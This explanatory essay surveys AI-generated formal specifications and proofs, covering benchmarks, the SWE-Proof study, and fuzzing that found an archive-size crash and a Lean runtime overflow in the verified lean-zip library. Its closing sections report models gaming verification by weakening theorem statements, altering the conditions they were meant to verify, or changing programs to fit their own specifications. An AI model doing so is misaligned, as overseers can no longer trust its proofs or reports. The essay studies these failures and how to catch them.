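Models are much worse at writing specifications than at writing code. In *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive programming problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and correct specifications for 57.16%. Claude Opus 4.7 came second on both, with 95.43% and 27.24%, and the open model Qwen 3.6 scored 82.50% and 0.40%.

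*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes specifications that reject valid answers and others that could let incorrect code through. Contradictions seem to be less common. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), about a verifier for languages such as C, found them in only a small fraction of specifications.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models write specifications for incorrect code. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems, 903 of them incorrect. They gave three models, including GPT-5.5, each problem's description and a program, and asked them to write a specification without telling them whether the program worked. An automatic verifier then compared the specification with the code.

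A good specification should make the verifier reject an incorrect program. Some of the models' specifications let incorrect programs pass, either because they were too weak to exclude wrong answers or because the models had followed the code and specified its bug as the intended behaviour. The researchers distinguished these cases by running the programs on test inputs. A weak specification accepts wrong answers as well as right ones, while one copied from the bug tends to reject right answers.

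The researchers also used each verifier result as a prediction of whether the program was correct. The formal specifications were worse predictors than HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons through the program in ordinary language. This is discouraging for specifications that a model writes without supervision, because contest problems have unusually clear descriptions.

### Specifications for real software issues

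*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. Without a formal specification, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of them, as measured by tests it couldn't see. But about a quarter of the patches that passed every test were wrong on some other input.

The share of resolved issues rose to 95.1% when the researchers supplied a correct formal specification, but it didn't improve when the model had to write its own specification and verify its code against it. Only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit, and most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour.

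For example, the plotting library Matplotlib was cutting off parts of some histograms because it calculated the edges of the plot from too few points. A specification that only required every point to lie within the edges would allow a plot with enormous empty margins. The specification that Ma and colleagues used rules this out by also requiring at least one point to touch each edge.

The gain of ten percentage points is probably an upper estimate of what a formal specification adds, because AI agents wrote the correct specifications with access to the finished patch and the hidden tests. The researchers checked that the specifications didn't reveal how to fix the code, but the specifications could still clarify points that the issue description left vague. Clarifying those points in plain English might have helped the model too, though a structured description in ordinary language didn't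 remove the errors that the tests had missed.

### A verified library under attack

The best-known test of AI-verified software is of lean-zip, the Lean version of the zlib compression library mentioned earlier. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean at the non-profit that develops it, ran the project with Claude. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) counts about 660 agent sessions and 653 merged pull requests between 19 February and 22 April 2026.

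*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking agent, also Claude, wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, based on known weaknesses in zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other bugs.

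One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. An archive records the size of each compressed file inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes, made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first.

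The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store `n` bytes, the runtime reserved `n + 24`, using the extra 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, this sum overflows when `n` is close to the largest possible number:

$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 = 2^{64} + 23 \;\longrightarrow\; 23$$

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. A malicious ZIP file could trigger it, and it affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

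Lean's developers fixed the runtime on 14 April 2026 in two releases, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.28.1* (2026). An oversized request now produces an out-of-memory error, and the developers added similar checks wherever the runtime reserves memory. There is no clear evidence that anyone has fixed lean-zip's archive reader. The runtime fix doesn't repair the reader, because it doesn't compare the stated size with the size of the archive.

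### What did the proofs contribute?

The fuzzing found no problems in the verified code, which is encouraging, but the theorems may not be the main reason. Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary programs, even those with no proofs. The fuzzing also tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, while lean-zip's main theorem is about getting the right data back.

That theorem would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both left the data unchanged. Zlib's existing tests rule this out by checking that lean-zip works with the real zlib format. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed, but an attacker can send any file. Guarding against attacks requires another theorem, for example that the decompressor handles every input within a fixed amount of memory.

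A similar pattern appeared long before AI provers. In 2011, researchers used a tool called Csmith to look for bugs in C compilers. They found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert, the verified compiler, but none in its verified optimisation steps. Both cases suggest that proofs protect the code they cover, and that testers should concentrate on the code around it.

### What the proof takes for granted

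The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for a proof to apply to the running program. For a program like lean-zip, this includes Lean's compiler and runtime, the operating system and the processor.

A compiler can break a verified program even when the proof is correct. Trail of Bits found a case involving a small piece of a string in which Lean's evaluator, which computes what an expression means, returned an empty string, while the compiled program returned the whole text. A developer could have proved that a function reveals none of the text and still shipped a program that revealed all of it. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory problem within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

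When code is translated from another language so that it can be verified, users also have to trust the translation. Lean can't check Python, so Ma and colleagues had agents rewrite each fix in a language that a verifier could check. They then compared the rewritten version with the real Python function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. For Lean, this comparison relied on an agent to translate the code back into Python, a step the researchers consider the weakest part of their guarantee. They also used axioms to describe the existing functions that each fix calls, and they tested these axioms but didn't prove them.

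A proof about exact real numbers can miss problems caused by floating-point rounding. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. According to the Lean talk, an attack by Ilya Mironov broke this protection by exploiting such rounding.

SampCert, a verified differential privacy library that Amazon's cloud service uses, generates noise with samplers that return whole numbers or exact fractions. Its developers also wrote their own tool to convert the Lean code for deployment, so users have to trust that tool but not Lean's compiler.

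Developers can shrink the trusted base by proving properties of the machine instructions themselves. CC describes evm-asm, a project that does this for the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the program that runs contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. By May 2026, AI agents had helped prove more than 52 of the virtual machine's basic operations. But ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that an attempt to prove optimised machine code equivalent to Lean functions worked only for tiny functions. Such proofs also assume that the processor follows its manual. In 1994, a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong, a flaw that no proof about software could have prevented.

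### Do verified parts make a verified whole?

De Moura expects verified components to fit together safely, because each is proved against a shared specification. He argues that most bugs today are at the boundaries between components. Proofs could prevent many of these, since a component's specification lists what it needs from the others.

CC points out that proving the Ethereum machine adds numbers correctly doesn't protect a contract from a flash loan attack, in which someone borrows a huge sum, uses it to distort a price, and repays it within the same transaction. Every addition in such an attack is correct, so preventing it by proof requires a statement of what the whole contract must never allow. To write that statement, someone has to think of the attack or of a general rule that excludes it.

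### Catching a bad specification

The simplest defence is to prove small test cases about each definition. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements and 608 basic facts about its definitions, together more than a third of the collection. A test that `x + 1` has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty polynomial definition. But such tests only catch mistakes that someone thinks to check for, and the author of a bad definition may choose examples that fit the same misunderstanding.

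A specification should also reject bad programs. Ma and colleagues required theirs to reject the original buggy code and most copies of the correct code with one operator changed. This check is useful, but Mistral's theorem about `plus2` would probably pass it, because the theorem rejects the program if the plus becomes a minus, the 2 becomes a 3, or either `X` becomes a `Y`. The theorem still accepts `wipesY` and `spins`, which the check would miss because they differ from `plus2` by more than one small change. To catch such cases, Ma and colleagues also had AI auditors try to write an incorrect program that satisfied each specification.

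Another method is to try to prove that the statement is false. AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and most of the results reveal faulty statements. A failed attempt doesn't show that a statement is sound. AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 audited statements, even though four of them were impossible to prove. This method also can't find a specification that is true but too weak, because its negation is false.

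Combining proofs with ordinary tests covers some of these gaps. ImperialViolet's post describes a decompressor for Zstandard, another compression format, that builds a table for decoding data. AI models proved in about 20 minutes that every table has the right size, gives each symbol the right number of entries, and never sends the decoder to an invalid entry. They also proved that each symbol has exactly one entry leading to any given next entry. But the theorem applies only if the function that builds the table returns one, so a function that always failed would satisfy it. Tests rule that out by checking that the function reproduces three sample tables from the format's official description.

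Comparing two independent specifications can also reveal mistakes in either one. De Moura gives the example of Rabia, a method for getting computers on a network to agree. When researchers in Singapore verified it again with Veil, a tool built on Lean, they found that an earlier verification contained an inconsistency two other tools had missed. But both specifications can contain the same misreading, and proving them equivalent takes a lot of work. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that success rates are very low on benchmarks requiring such proofs. It is also often unclear whether a failure comes from the specification, the code or the prover.

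### How much do people still have to read?

CC cites an estimate from the paper Lean Atlas that 95% to 99% of proofs need no human review because Lean's kernel checks them. Taken naively, this would make review 20 to 100 times faster.

Reviewers save less effort when a statement depends on unfamiliar definitions. Mistral's theorem about `plus2` is three lines long, but its meaning depends on the seven rules that define `ceval` and on several other definitions. A mistake in the rule for `while` could change which programs count as finishing. The reviewer has to read all these definitions, but only once, because later theorems about the same language can reuse them.

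*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a project that divided the work this way. Over 1,595 sessions, agents wrote proofs about parts of liblzma, a widely used C decompression library. People controlled the specifications and had to approve any changes to them. The 22 finished theorems show that the covered functions are memory-safe under stated conditions. The work also exposed undefined behaviour, meaning an operation whose result the C standard doesn't define. The theorems still rely on assumptions about functions outside the project, so reviewers have to read those assumptions too.

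### What if the same model writes the specification and the proof?

De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers every input, which is true if the statement is fixed. If the prover can also edit the statement, weakening it may be the easiest way to finish the proof. The size limit in the first version of lean-zip's main theorem came about this way.

Other cases are closer to cheating. *LiveFMBench* (2026) shows a model altering the conditions it was supposed to verify, and the verifier then accepting the result. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that existing methods for generating specifications don't check whether the model has quietly changed the program to fit its specification. Tools such as comparator prevent this when a person has supplied the statement beforehand, but they have nothing to compare against if the model also wrote the original statement.

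Even an honest model can write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the specification. If it misreads an issue as being only about keeping points inside a plot, both will rest on that assumption, and the proof will succeed. This plausibly explains why Claude's own specifications didn't help it resolve more issues in *SWE-Proof*. Leanstral faced the same difficulty when Mistral used it to search for Rust bugs. It had to guess what programmers intended, and most of its reports were false alarms.

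Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two jobs within one system. The model first worked out what the program should do from its description, before seeing the code. In a second step, a model judged the specification and could accept it even if the code failed to meet it, so that the system didn't reward specifications merely because the code met them. The system still accepted some weak and misguided specifications.

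It is safer for a person to approve the specification first and keep it where the model can't edit it, as with comparator's challenge file. A different model can look for bad programs that the specification allows. De Moura also wants the verifier to be independent of the company that supplies the AI, because he sees a conflict of interest when one vendor provides both. Lean already gives Mistral's customers that independence for proofs, but they have to arrange it themselves for specifications.
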